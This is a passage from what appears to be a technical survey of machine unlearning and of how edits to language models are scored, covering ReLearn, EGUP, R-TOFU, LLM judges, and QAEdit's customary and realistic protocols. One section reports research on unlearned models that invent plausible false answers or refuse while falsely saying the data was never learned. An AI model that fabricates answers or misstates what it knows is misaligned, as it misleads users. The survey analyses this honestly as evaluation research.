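A name and its replacement may have different numbers of tokens, so the developers have to track which positions correspond. Also, once the altered text has introduced Jon, the model will predict "Jon" when his name comes up again. Copying that prediction uncorrected would teach the model to change Harry's name in the middle of a story.

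The method needs distinctive terms to replace. It works for a series of novels full of invented names, and it could work for a private individual. Gu and colleagues argue that it doesn't extend naturally to broad fields such as hazardous biology. A laboratory procedure consists mostly of ordinary scientific vocabulary, so replacing a few names would leave it intact.

### A plausible alternative

Other methods write a new answer for each forgotten question. In section 1, *ReLearn* served as an example of a definition that only rules out the old answer. The training data that it uses are much more specific. A language model first writes four variants of each forgotten question: a simple rewording, one with added context, one with noise and one that approaches the information differently (such as asking for the parts of an email address). It then answers each variant in deliberately vague terms.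 An answer has to meet three conditions:

- it contains none of the original sensitive content;
- it is relevant to the question;
- it introduces no new sensitive content.

A language model checks every answer against safety criteria and sends failures back for rewriting. The original answer to "How can fans contact Priya Gupta?" was an email address. A suitable replacement is that fans can use "conventional electronic communication channels".

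*ReLearn* then fine-tunes the model on these answers and on parts of them as sentence completions, mixed with an equal amount of general data. To protect the retain set, the objective also includes the usual training loss on its answers and a KL divergence that keeps the predictions close to the original model's. The old answer's probability falls because the new answers take its place, not because any term lowers it directly.

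A vague answer is useful because it is true of almost anyone, but some questions are harder to answer vaguely than others. If someone asks what year an author was born, "in the twentieth century" still reveals part of the answer, and anything vaguer hardly counts as a reply.

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) trains the model to give specific answers that are plausible but false. NPO often leads to nonsensical output because it has no preferred answer to learn from, so this method supplies one. For the question about Takashi Nakamura's parents, the rejected answer would be the mechanic and the florist, and an invented preferred answer might be a teacher and a nurse. With only one alternative per question, the model would learn to state that false answer with confidence, so the method samples several. A model that divides its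 probability among five pairs of professions is less certain, though each reply may sound just as sure. A later section on repeated sampling discusses this problem.

Liu and colleagues predict the "pure answer" to a question, meaning the answer of a model that had never seen the information, and use this prediction to decide when to stop unlearning. Their method, EGUP, works alongside gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods. It gives GPT-4o several example questions, each with its original and pure answers, and GPT-4o then guesses the pure answer to each new question. For Al-Kuwaiti's genre, it guessed "Science Fiction". This was close to the actual pure answer, "Alternate History", which is usually considered a branch of science fiction.

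During unlearning, EGUP compares the model's loss on the original answer with its loss on the guess. If the loss is 1.5 for the original answer, "French Literature", and 2.5 for the guess, "Science Fiction", the model still assigns the original answer a higher probability, so unlearning should continue. Once the loss on "French Literature" rises above 2.5, the model assigns the true answer a lower probability than an uninformed guess, and a penalty should limit further unlearning. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty this way in their text, but their pseudocode applies it in the opposite case, when the original answer has the lower loss. The version in the text fits the stated purpose better.

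The penalty makes sense because a model that has never heard of an author would still give some probability to the right genre. Making that probability extremely small overshoots the reference. EGUP also unlearns examples less strongly when they resemble the retain set, since a retrained model would probably still answer them well.

Examples of suitable answers can be hard to get. In TOFU, the model learns about fictitious authors through fine-tuning, so the version from before fine-tuning can supply answers unaffected by that information. If a model learned the information during its original training, there may be no earlier version without it.

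### Refuse or invent?

*TULIP* and *Unlearners Can Lie*, both from 2026, disagree about whether an unlearned model should give plausible but incorrect answers. *TULIP* presents it as a strength of its method that the unlearned model often gives such answers, as the reference model does. It accepts that refusals may be desirable for safety, but says they depart from the goal of behaving as if the model had never seen the data. *Unlearners Can Lie* classifies an invented substitute as dishonest, along with a refusal that the model abandons when someone rephrases the question.

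One example is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of severe cardiovascular risks. After unlearning with RMU, a model produced an invented description of the drug, while NPO led to repetitive tokens. The invented description is more dangerous because a reader will immediately see that something is wrong with repeated tokens. An invented answer can also harm someone who had nothing to do with the request. If a model replaces an unlearned phone number with a random one, that number may belong to somebody else.

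The main objection to refusals is that they can reveal what the developers removed. If a model answers questions about every real politician and makes up careers for politicians who don't exist, but refuses to discuss one person, anyone who tries a few names will notice the exception and may conclude that this person asked for deletion. Liu and colleagues raise a related concern that excessive unlearning can make a model respond differently than it does to unfamiliar questions, which makes the unlearning easier to detect.

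Refusals can also be dishonest. Some common templates include the statement that the information wasn't in the training data, which is false if the model learned it and the developers suppressed it later. "I can't provide that" would be accurate, but it reveals even more clearly that the information exists.

The conflict is more serious when the reference model makes up answers about unfamiliar names, because an honest refusal then stands out. If the reference model usually declines to answer, a refusal is both honest and close to the reference. Developers could reduce the conflict by training the model to decline questions about unfamiliar people in general, not only those in the forget set. The question matters less for a copyrighted novel, because a generic continuation of a story makes no factual claim that could mislead anyone.

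### Targets for written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can also contain the forgotten information. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) added written reasoning to the TOFU questions and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on them. One question asks which award the author Xin Lee Williams received for "The City That Crumbled". In the training data, both the reasoning, which GPT-4o wrote, and the answer that follows it name the Northern Star Award.

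Yoon and colleagues compared three refusal targets. Answer IDK replaces only the final answer and leaves the reasoning out of the loss. Direct IDK also replaces the reasoning with a short apology. Reasoned IDK replaces it with several paragraphs, written by GPT-4o, in which the model considers the question, finds that it doesn't recognise the author or the book, and gives up. These were the results when the forget set covered 1% of the authors, with scores from 0 (nothing forgotten) to 1:

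| Target | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the reasoning | Usefulness on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer IDK | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Direct IDK | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

With Answer IDK, the model can name the award in its reasoning and then say it doesn't know. Reasoned IDK did best on average, but it made the model somewhat less useful, and its advantage shrank as the forget set grew. When the forget set covered 10% of the authors, it scored only 0.39 for answers and 0.18 for reasoning.

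Gradient ascent can be used to lower the probability of the reasoning alone or of both the reasoning and the answer. When the forget set covered 1% of the authors, targeting the reasoning alone produced more forgetting in the final answers (0.57) than targeting both (0.38). Yoon and colleagues suggest that disrupting the reasoning removes the steps the model needs to reach the answer. The pattern did not hold for larger forget sets.

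The target also has to cover cases where the model doesn't reason. Yoon and colleagues forced some of the unlearned models to skip their reasoning or keep it to one short phrase. With Direct IDK, forgetting had seemed complete after four rounds of training, but the answers without reasoning still overlapped strongly with the forgotten ones. One likely cause is that every training example placed the refusal after some reasoning text, so the model never learned to refuse without it.

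## How is a generated answer scored as right or wrong?

Suppose a model names Philipp Lenard as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and an edit should correct this to the target output "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". After one edit, the model answers "Wilhelm Conrad Schmidt", which is wrong. After another, it answers "It was Röntgen who received it", which is right. Editing studies have to mark thousands of such answers, so most of them use automatic scores, and several common ones prefer Schmidt:

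| Score | "Wilhelm Conrad Schmidt" | "It was Röntgen who received it" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Substring match, with "Röntgen" as an alias | 0 | 1 |
| Share of target words in the right place | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| BLEU, using single words and pairs | 0.58 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

### Scores based on probabilities

The least demanding score ignores what the model writes. It counts an edit as a success if

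p("Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" | question) > p("Philipp Lenard" | question)

If the test is whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, a model that gives Röntgen's full name a probability of 0.02 and Lenard's 0.01 passes, although it writes something else 97% of the time. This score treats the old answer as the only serious alternative. It also favors short names, because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens of Röntgen's name have probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the whole name has 0.38 and scores below a one-token name with 0.40, even if the remaining probability goes to "Wilhelm Röntgen", which is also correct.

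Another score is the share of target tokens that the model gets right. If each word is a token and the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", then "Wilhelm Conrad Schmidt" matches two of three. The first three words of the other answer, "It was Röntgen", match one of three, and only because "Röntgen" is the third word in both.

Testers usually calculate this share under teacher forcing, which can make the two models look equally good. The second model gets the first word wrong because it predicts "It". The tester then feeds it "Wilhelm", and it may well predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen" next, so it also gets two out of three. Unlike MEND's strict test, many later tests report the average. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that this average gives credit for parts of a wrong answer. The next section covers how much such choices inflate the results.

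### Scores based on wording

Exact match accepts only the target string, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Substring match accepts any output that contains the target or a listed alias. The right answer about Röntgen passes only if the list includes his surname alone, but then the wrong answer "Röntgen lost to Philipp Lenard" would pass too.

Alias lists are rarely complete. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found that its lists lacked some valid answers when many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym.

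ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Precision is the length of this series divided by the length of the output, and recall is its length divided by that of the target. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "Wilhelm Conrad Schmidt", the common subsequence has two words, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67. "It was Röntgen who received it" has six words and shares one with the target, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 2 × (1/18) / (1/2) = 2/9, or 0.22. Some studies report only recall, which never falls when the model adds words, so "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen did not receive it" has a recall of 1.

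BLEU measures what share of the output's word sequences also occur in the target. It normally uses sequences of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the target. The version in the table uses only single words and pairs. "Wilhelm Conrad Schmidt" shares two of its three words and one of its two pairs with the target, so it scores √(2/3 × 1/2) = 0.58. The right answer shares one word and no pair, so it scores 0. With sequences of up to four words, both would score 0 unless the tester applied a correction for missing matches. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it compares many sentences at once, and it is a poor fit for a three-word name.

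### Scores based on meaning

Embedding scores compare texts as vectors. The simplest kind uses one vector for each text and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. BERTScore uses one vector for each token, which a language model computes from the token and its context. To calculate recall, BERTScore pairs each target token with the most similar output token and averages the similarities. For precision, it pairs each output token with the most similar target token instead. F1 combines precision and recall.

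BERTScore can give credit for words with nearly the same meaning, such as "doctor" and "physician", but it can still score Schmidt above the right answer. Suppose that identical words have a similarity of 1 and that "Schmidt" and "Röntgen", both German surnames after the same first names, have a similarity of 0.8. The wrong answer then has a recall of (1 + 1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.93. The right answer has no close match for "Wilhelm" or "Conrad", and if their best matches have a similarity of 0.6, its recall is only (0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.73. These similarities are invented, but the problem is general, because a factual answer may depend on a single name or year, and other names and years often have similar vectors.

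An entailment check uses a classifier to determine whether one text implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The tester combines the question with the model's answer to form the first text, because the answer alone would not make clear what Röntgen received. The second text is the target written as a statement, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen received the first Nobel Prize in Physics". The classifier should find that the right answer implies this statement, as long as it treats the surname as enough. The Schmidt answer should be found to contradict the statement, or possibly to leave it open, since two people can share a prize, and it fails in either case.

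Some checks accept a generated answer only if it and the target answer imply each other. This is too strict for most factual edits, because it rejects an answer that adds a true detail the target doesn't imply, such as Röntgen's discovery of X-rays. Scoring a long answer as a whole can also miss one sentence that contradicts the rest.

An LLM judge reads the question, the target and the answer, then gives a verdict according to written instructions. A capable judge should accept the Röntgen answer and reject the Schmidt one. The instructions can settle doubtful cases in advance. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), for example, reproduces a grading prompt under which the first name "Michelle" counts as correct when the surname is clear from the question.

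### Does the choice of score change which editor wins?

Pohl and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four editors: MEMIT, fine-tuning with LoRA (which trains small added matrices), in-context editing with all the edits in the prompt, and a version that retrieves only the four edits closest to the question. They took 2,048 examples from each of four datasets and made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL. They then applied every score that a dataset allowed. These are the results for GPT-J on CounterFact:

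| Editor | New answer more probable than old | Share of target tokens | Substring in 20 generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | **0.866** | 0.312 | 0.462 |
| Retrieved edits in prompt | 0.800 | 0.365 | 0.505 |
| All edits in prompt | 0.794 | **0.391** | **0.511** |
| LoRA | 0.688 | 0.356 | 0.442 |
| No edit | 0.614 | 0.095 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four if the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, last by share of tokens, and third by generated text. The same happened with GPT2-XL. The standard CounterFact score compares the two probabilities, so a reader of ordinary CounterFact results would have picked MEMIT.

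The scores still mostly ranked the editors in the same order, but the gaps between editors varied a lot from one score to another. On MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, MEMIT scored barely higher than the unedited GPT-J by share of tokens (0.211 to 0.204) but three times as high by generated text (0.153 to 0.050).

The mix of questions also affects the score. On RippleEdits, which tests the consequences of an edit, the unedited GPT-J had the highest score for generated text, 0.543. Some of the questions check that the model still gives the answers it gave before the edit, and an unedited model gets all of those right. An average over both kinds of question can therefore give a high score to an editor that changes nothing.

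Pohl and colleagues also checked substring matching against human ratings. They had GPT-J generate 64 tokens per question, selected 200 examples and asked raters whether the first answer in each text was correct. In 150 of the examples, at least one editor had produced its first match only in the second half of the text. Substring matching rejected few correct answers once the text had at least ten tokens, but it accepted more and more wrong ones beyond about 30. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote that he had worked in the Italian Parliament, but substring matching accepted the answer because the text later gave Rome as his place of birth.

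As the texts grew longer, the version with retrieved edits seemed to gain on the version with all edits, but much of that gain probably came from these false matches. The researchers deliberately chose many late matches, so the error rates they measured are likely higher than those in the full datasets. The two models are also old and small. The results are good evidence that the ranking of editors can depend on how answers are scored, but weak evidence about which editor is best today.

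### How reliable are LLM judges on short answers?

A good judge agrees with people more often than string matching does. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compared judges with human verdicts on 400 questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, using Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The best judges, two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88. Substring matching reached 0.64, exact match 0.47, and the weakest judge, Gemma-2B, 0.26. If half of the answers are right, so that chance agreement is 50%, these scores correspond to agreement on 94%, 82%, 74% and 63% of the answers.

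More recent checks of other judges give similar figures for the better ones. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) agreed with a human annotator on 98% of answers to questions with a single correct answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports judge accuracy of 92% for short answers and 94% for long ones. Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. The annotators in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) sometimes disagreed with one another, though the judge closely matched their majority vote.

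A weak judge model can be less accurate than string matching. On the 200 hand-rated examples from Pohl and colleagues, with texts cut to 24 tokens, Mistral-7B was right in 63% to 76% of cases, depending on the dataset. Substring matching was right in 88% to 92%, and Qwen2.5-32B in 90% to 96%.

Even an accurate judge can be biased in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The two agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the raters accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that the raters rejected. GPT-4o got 72.0% right according to the raters and 62.1% according to the judge. Many of the disputed answers may have been correct but not specific enough for the judge. The same could happen if an edited model answers "a German physicist" instead of giving a name, although legal answers leave more room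 for this than names do.

Verdicts also depend on the prompt. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), a Mistral-7B judge with an open prompt, which left the reasoning to the model, changed 18% of its verdicts across repeated runs on the same answers, even at temperature zero. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how stable newer judges' verdicts are when the prompt is reworded. Kimi K3's stability score was 0.948 for factual correctness and 0.832 for coherence, and GLM-5.2's scores were 0.880 and 0.616. Judges therefore seem more stable on factual correctness than on coherence. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of three judges from different providers so that it depends less on any one model.

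The prompt has to cover answers that start right and then go wrong. Suppose an edited model writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. No, it was Philipp Lenard." Pohl and colleagues asked their raters and judges to consider only the first answer, so this would pass. The prompt in *Too Consistent to Detect* allows hedging but rejects any answer that contradicts the target. *Why Don't You Know?* also rejects "Röntgen or Lenard".

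Judging only the first answer makes sense for a model like GPT-J, which often continues with unrelated questions after answering. The user of a chat model reads the whole reply, so all of it should count. This matters especially for editing, because an edit can make the new answer probable without removing the old one. Yang and colleagues found that two editors, GRACE and WISE, did badly mainly because the models added wrong information after the right answer.

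For counterfactual edits, the judge also needs an instruction to assume that the new fact is true. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a judge that relies on its own knowledge will mark the successful edit as wrong. Pohl and colleagues gave their judges this instruction.

### Running the program

Correct programs for the same task can have little text in common. To find the largest number in a list, for example, a program can call Python's `max` function, sort the list and take the last entry, or go through the numbers one by one.

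Early work on editing code models nevertheless scored outputs by textual overlap. In *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from 21,055 requests for Python code and 16,020 functions to describe in words. They compared each output with a human-written reference by exact match, BLEU and ROUGE-L. After edits with MEMIT, CodeLlama reproduced the reference program exactly in 8.2% of cases and averaged 42.2 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. Neither figure measures how many of the programs worked. Li and colleagues also inspected 50 outputs of the unedited CodeLlama that differed from the reference. They found that 45 differed in meaning, while the other five were apparently equivalent programs that exact match had rejected.

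A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results, so it accepts any program that computes the right thing. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If a model writes n programs and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of five programs pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

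Passing the tests doesn't show that an edit worked, though. Suppose the edit should teach the model that `max` now returns both the largest number and its position. A program can pass without calling `max` by looping through the list to find both.

*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) runs each generated program twice to check that it uses the updated function. The program is scored as correct only if it passes all tests with the updated function and fails at least one with the old function. A program that solves the problem without the function passes both times, so it is scored as wrong. The benchmark contains 670 problems based on 161 invented updates to Python functions. Fine-tuning the models on documentation of the updates did not improve their results, but careful fine-tuning on examples of the updated functions did. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization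 for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) uses the same measure to evaluate a newer editor.

Flawed tests can make this method give wrong scores. GPT-4 wrote the tests, and many at first called the updated function to calculate the expected result. These tests failed with the old function whatever the program did, so a program that ignored the update could count as a success. Liu and colleagues replaced these calls with fixed values.

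Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, report workarounds separately from correct uses of the changed function. They invented changes to 140 Python functions and let each edited model write five programs per problem. They kept only problems for which the model had used the function before the edit. After editing with GRACE, CodeLlama solved 41% of these problems, 13% by using the changed function correctly and 28% by a workaround. On a further set of problems that could be solved only with the changed function, none of the seven editing methods scored above 20% with any of the three models. That set is probably small, since all the scores on it are multiples of 10%.

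Checking only that a program compiles is much too lenient. After many successive edits with the editing method PMET, CodeQwen wrote "defdefdef" over and over. Python accepts this as a valid name, so every problem had at least one program that compiled, but no program passed its tests.

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether the model writes the current function call, such as `torch.linalg.svd` rather than the outdated `torch.svd`. It includes only prompts for which the unedited model chose the outdated call all three times. This directly measures whether the model has adopted the change, but a program with the right call can still fail elsewhere. Combining this check with tests catches more errors, but neither will reveal a security flaw or an error on inputs that the tests leave out.

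### Which score suits which target?

The comparison of probabilities remains useful for developing an editor, because it registers small changes long before they appear in the text. For judging what users will get, the choice depends on the target:

| Target output | Suitable score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A name, date or other short fact | A capable LLM judge, or substring match with aliases on a short output | Accidental matches, and contradictions after the right answer |
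| A passage to reproduce word for word | Exact match, with BLEU or ROUGE-L for partial success | A wrong number or name hardly lowers the overlap |
| A passage to learn from | Entailment checks or a judge, applied to one fact at a time | Facts that nobody thought to check |
| A described behaviour, such as a negative opinion | A judge or classifier, plus human ratings of a sample | The judge and the user may understand the description differently |
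| A refusal | A judge with a definition of refusal | A reply can decline to answer and still reveal the information |
| A whole distribution | KL divergence or perplexity on existing texts | Good scores on those texts don't guarantee good generated text |
| A program | Tests, plus a check that the program uses the change | Workarounds and incomplete tests |

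## Do edits that pass standard tests survive free generation?

Most published scores for model editors come from tests that use teacher forcing, which feeds the target output to the edited model token by token. These tests also ignore anything the model would have written after the target output. A user has no target output to feed in and reads whatever the model writes. Yang and colleagues tested editors under a user's conditions and found that, on average, less than half of the reported success remained.

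### QAEdit and the two protocols

QAEdit, the dataset built for this comparison, has 19,249 questions, of which 3,610 come from Natural Questions (real Google searches), 11,313 from TriviaQA and 4,326 from SimpleQA. The target output is the dataset's own answer, such as "Horacio Coppola" for "To whom was Grete Stern married?" GPT-4 marked the subject of each question, which ROME and MEMIT need, and wrote a paraphrase of the question to test whether the edit generalizes.

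Unlike CounterFact's false statements, the targets in QAEdit are corrections, which is closer to why people would want to edit a model. Yang and colleagues used only questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly, between 10,213 and 12,715 for each of three models. They made one edit at a time, starting from the original model, and scored the results under two protocols:

| | Customary protocol | Realistic protocol |
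|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | The question after "Please answer the question" |
| Producing the answer | Teacher forcing | Free generation with greedy decoding |
| End of the answer | At the target's length | At a stop signal, such as a full stop, line break or end marker |
| Score | Share of target tokens | Right or wrong, according to GPT-4o-mini |

Teacher forcing is popular partly because it takes little compute. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester appends the target to the question and gets predictions for all its tokens from a single run of the model. Free generation needs a separate run for each token. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) also say that earlier work relied on teacher forcing to save compute. Teacher forcing also fixes the answer's length to match the target, so a two-token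 target yields exactly two predictions to score.

These are the reliability scores on QAEdit for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Editor | Customary | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 |

Across all the editors and models, average reliability on QAEdit fell from 0.956 under the customary protocol to 0.389 under the realistic one. The drop isn't mainly due to QAEdit's questions, since reliability also fell on zsRE (from 0.956 to 0.438) and CounterFact (from 0.965 to 0.557).

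The realistic protocol also changes which editor looks best. WISE and GRACE score higher than ROME in the first column but far lower in the second. MEND's result depends heavily on the model. On Mistral-7b, it scored 0.544 under the realistic protocol, close to ROME's 0.555.

### Where the score goes

To find out which of the four choices mattered, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 random questions from QAEdit. They left out MEND, which was incompatible with this model, and used a corrected version of ROME. In this table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

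| Protocol | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| With an instruction in the prompt | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| With free generation | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| With the LLM judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| With natural stopping | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

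Adding only an instruction to answer the question lowers ROME's score from 0.985 to 0.930. The same change cuts GRACE's score by more than half, apparently because the few added words prevent a match with the stored edit.

Free generation then reduces ROME's score from 0.930 to 0.851, because the tester no longer corrects a wrong token before the model predicts the next one. For example, if an edited model began its answer about Grete Stern's husband with "Horatio" instead of "Horacio", it might continue with "Nelson" instead of "Coppola".

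This step affects only answers with at least one wrong token, and a strict test like MEND's would have rejected those answers even without free generation. The inflation at this step therefore comes from combining teacher forcing with partial credit.

Scoring answers by the judge's verdict instead of the share of matching tokens removes more partial credit and lowers ROME's score from 0.851 to 0.783. The answers are still cut off at the target's length, so the judge's input is only the first few words. When the model generates until it reaches a stop signal, the score falls to 0.556. This last drop of 0.227 is more than half of ROME's total loss.

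The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. With the bare question, free generation lowers ROME's score by only 0.018, because the question exactly matches the wording used in the edit and the model rarely gets a token wrong. But natural stopping then lowers the score from 0.954 to 0.478.

The absolute scores are also less certain than they look. ROME scored 0.556 here but 0.691 in the main experiment, on the same model and under the same realistic protocol. With 3,000 questions, random sampling would normally account for only one or two percentage points of that difference, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the rest.

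### Failing to learn or failing to stop?

Yang and colleagues give three examples of what edited models write after the target:

| Question | Target | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics? | Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | The name, three times in a row |
| Who was the first lady nominated member of the Rajya Sabha? | Mary Kom | A statement that Mary Kom was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics |
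| When does April Fools' Day end at noon? | April 1st | "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" |

All three outputs begin with the target, so they pass if the tester truncates them to the target's length. The text that follows the target is more harmful in some outputs than in others. Someone who reads Röntgen's name three times still learns who won the prize. The boxing fact is irrelevant, and the last answer contradicts itself.

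Under the judge's instructions, a repeated answer counts as wrong, so part of the fall may reflect whether the model stops rather than whether it has learned the new fact. The controls partly support this, most clearly for FT-M. With the bare question, all of its answers were right when cut at the target's length, but only 20.2% passed when the model was left to stop on its own. The model had evidently learned to produce the target but kept writing after it.

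One likely cause is the training objective. An editor that raises the probability of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" doesn't train the model to end its answer there unless the target also contains an end marker. The prompt also matters. With the instruction, which presents the question and answer in a "Q:" and "A:" format, natural stopping lowered FT-M's score by 0.223 instead of 0.798. A different prompt is unlikely to change how well the edit was learned, so much of the larger drop probably occurred because the model didn't infer that a short answer was enough.

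The objection doesn't explain everything. With the instruction, 21.7% of ROME's answers were wrong even when cut at the target's length. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores of GRACE and WISE mainly to false information after a right answer. In the controls with an instruction, this fits only WISE, whose score fell from 0.482 to 0.108 when the models could write past the target's length. GRACE scored only 0.003 even when answers were cut at that length, so its edits usually had no effect on the answer.

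False additions are also a problem for users, whatever caused them. A developer could remove repetitions automatically, but couldn't cut every answer at the right length without knowing the correct answer. For example, "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" has no full stop or line break before the error to mark where to cut.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the failed answers were repetitions and how many contained false or irrelevant statements. A judge that ignored harmless repetition would probably have scored ROME between 0.556 and 0.783. The paper also lacks a comparable figure for unedited models on questions they can answer, which would show how much the models already ran on before the edit.

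### A thousand edits in a row

So far, each edit started from the original model. A model in use would accumulate edits, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 successive edits and tested all of them at the end. The questions were ones that all three unedited models had answered wrongly. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Editor | Reliability, customary | Reliability, realistic | Locality, realistic |
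|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.973 | 0.531 | 0.072 |
| WISE | 0.802 | 0.195 | 0.184 |
| GRACE | 0.370 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| MEMIT | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| ROME | 0.114 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MEND | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

FT-M had the highest reliability on all three models, including 0.454 on Mistral-7b and 0.229 on Llama-3-8b. But its locality on Llama-2 was 0.072, so the edited model had lost nearly all of its original behaviour on unrelated questions. GRACE preserved that behaviour perfectly but learned almost none of the edits.

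The editors other than FT-M had an average reliability of about 3%, according to the paper's table. The paper gives their average as 9.3%, but that figure includes FT-M.

MEND scored zero under both the realistic protocol and the customary one, so the realistic protocol doesn't explain its failure. After some edits, the gradients come from a model that MEND's editing network wasn't trained on, and its updates no longer suit that model. In a separate test, MEND already scored zero after 100 edits, whether it made them one at a time or in batches of up to 16.

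A smaller experiment with MEMIT shows how the damage builds up. Yang and colleagues split 100 questions into five batches, edited the model on each batch in turn, and retested the earlier batches after each step. Reliability on the first batch started high but fell sharply with later edits. Later batches were also less reliable right after editing, so the model was both losing old edits and becoming harder to edit.

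The gap between the protocols could be extreme for FT-M. After 1,000 edits from zsRE, it scored 0.879 on Llama-3-8b under the customary protocol and 0.013 under the realistic one.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attribute much of fine-tuning's poor record in model editing to finishing one edit before starting the next. Their method, LocFT-BF, instead goes through the whole set of edits repeatedly in small batches and changes only a carefully chosen part of the model. It needs all the edits to be available together, so it doesn't directly solve the problem of requests that arrive over months.

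### How researchers test editors in 2026

Although EtCon's evaluation let models write until they stopped, some recent papers still use teacher forcing for their main results. Jeong, Kim and Kang (*KLOD*, 2026) score reliability and generality by the share of correct tokens under teacher forcing, although they cite the criticism that this overestimates performance. In an appendix, they also test 500 of their 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct with free generation. The model writes up to 32 tokens, and they cut the text at the first full stop or line break. The result must match the target exactly, ignoring capitalisation, punctuation, articles and spacing.

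| Editor | Reliability, teacher forcing | Reliability, free generation | Generality, teacher forcing | Generality, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 66.6% | 59.4% | 52.2% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 99.8% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 99.6% | 47.4% | 48.0% |

LocFT-BF and KLOD lose almost nothing here. An exact match also means that the model ended its sentence or line directly after the target, so edited models don't always run on. The check is limited because it uses the prompts from the edit requests without an added instruction and ignores everything after the first sentence. The choice of cases may also slightly affect AlphaEdit's fall of almost 14 points, because the teacher-forcing score covers all 3,000 edits.

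In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) let the model generate freely, but they fix the length of its answer to the number of tokens in the target and score the share of its tokens that match. Their editor, which builds on GRACE, reaches a reliability of 0.99 or 1.00 on each of four models after 1,000 zsRE edits.

One of the controls on QAEdit used this same setup, with a bare question, free generation stopped at the target's length, and scoring by token match. GRACE scored 0.996 in that control. Its score fell to 0.301 when generation stopped naturally and a judge scored the answers, and to zero when the prompt also included an instruction. HoReN is designed to recognise reworded questions better than GRACE does, so it may well avoid part of that fall. Its published reliability score doesn't measure this, because a model that wrote the right name and then contradicted it would still get full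 marks.

Ikram and colleagues follow the realistic protocol of Yang and colleagues, with and without its question-answering prompt. Their editor, CrispEdit, is a form of fine-tuning that removes the parts of each update most likely to damage the model's general abilities. These are the reliability scores, in per cent, for 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Editor | zsRE, with prompt | zsRE, bare | CounterFact, with prompt | CounterFact, bare |
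|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrispEdit, all edits together | 80.5 | 57.4 | 79.4 | 38.4 |
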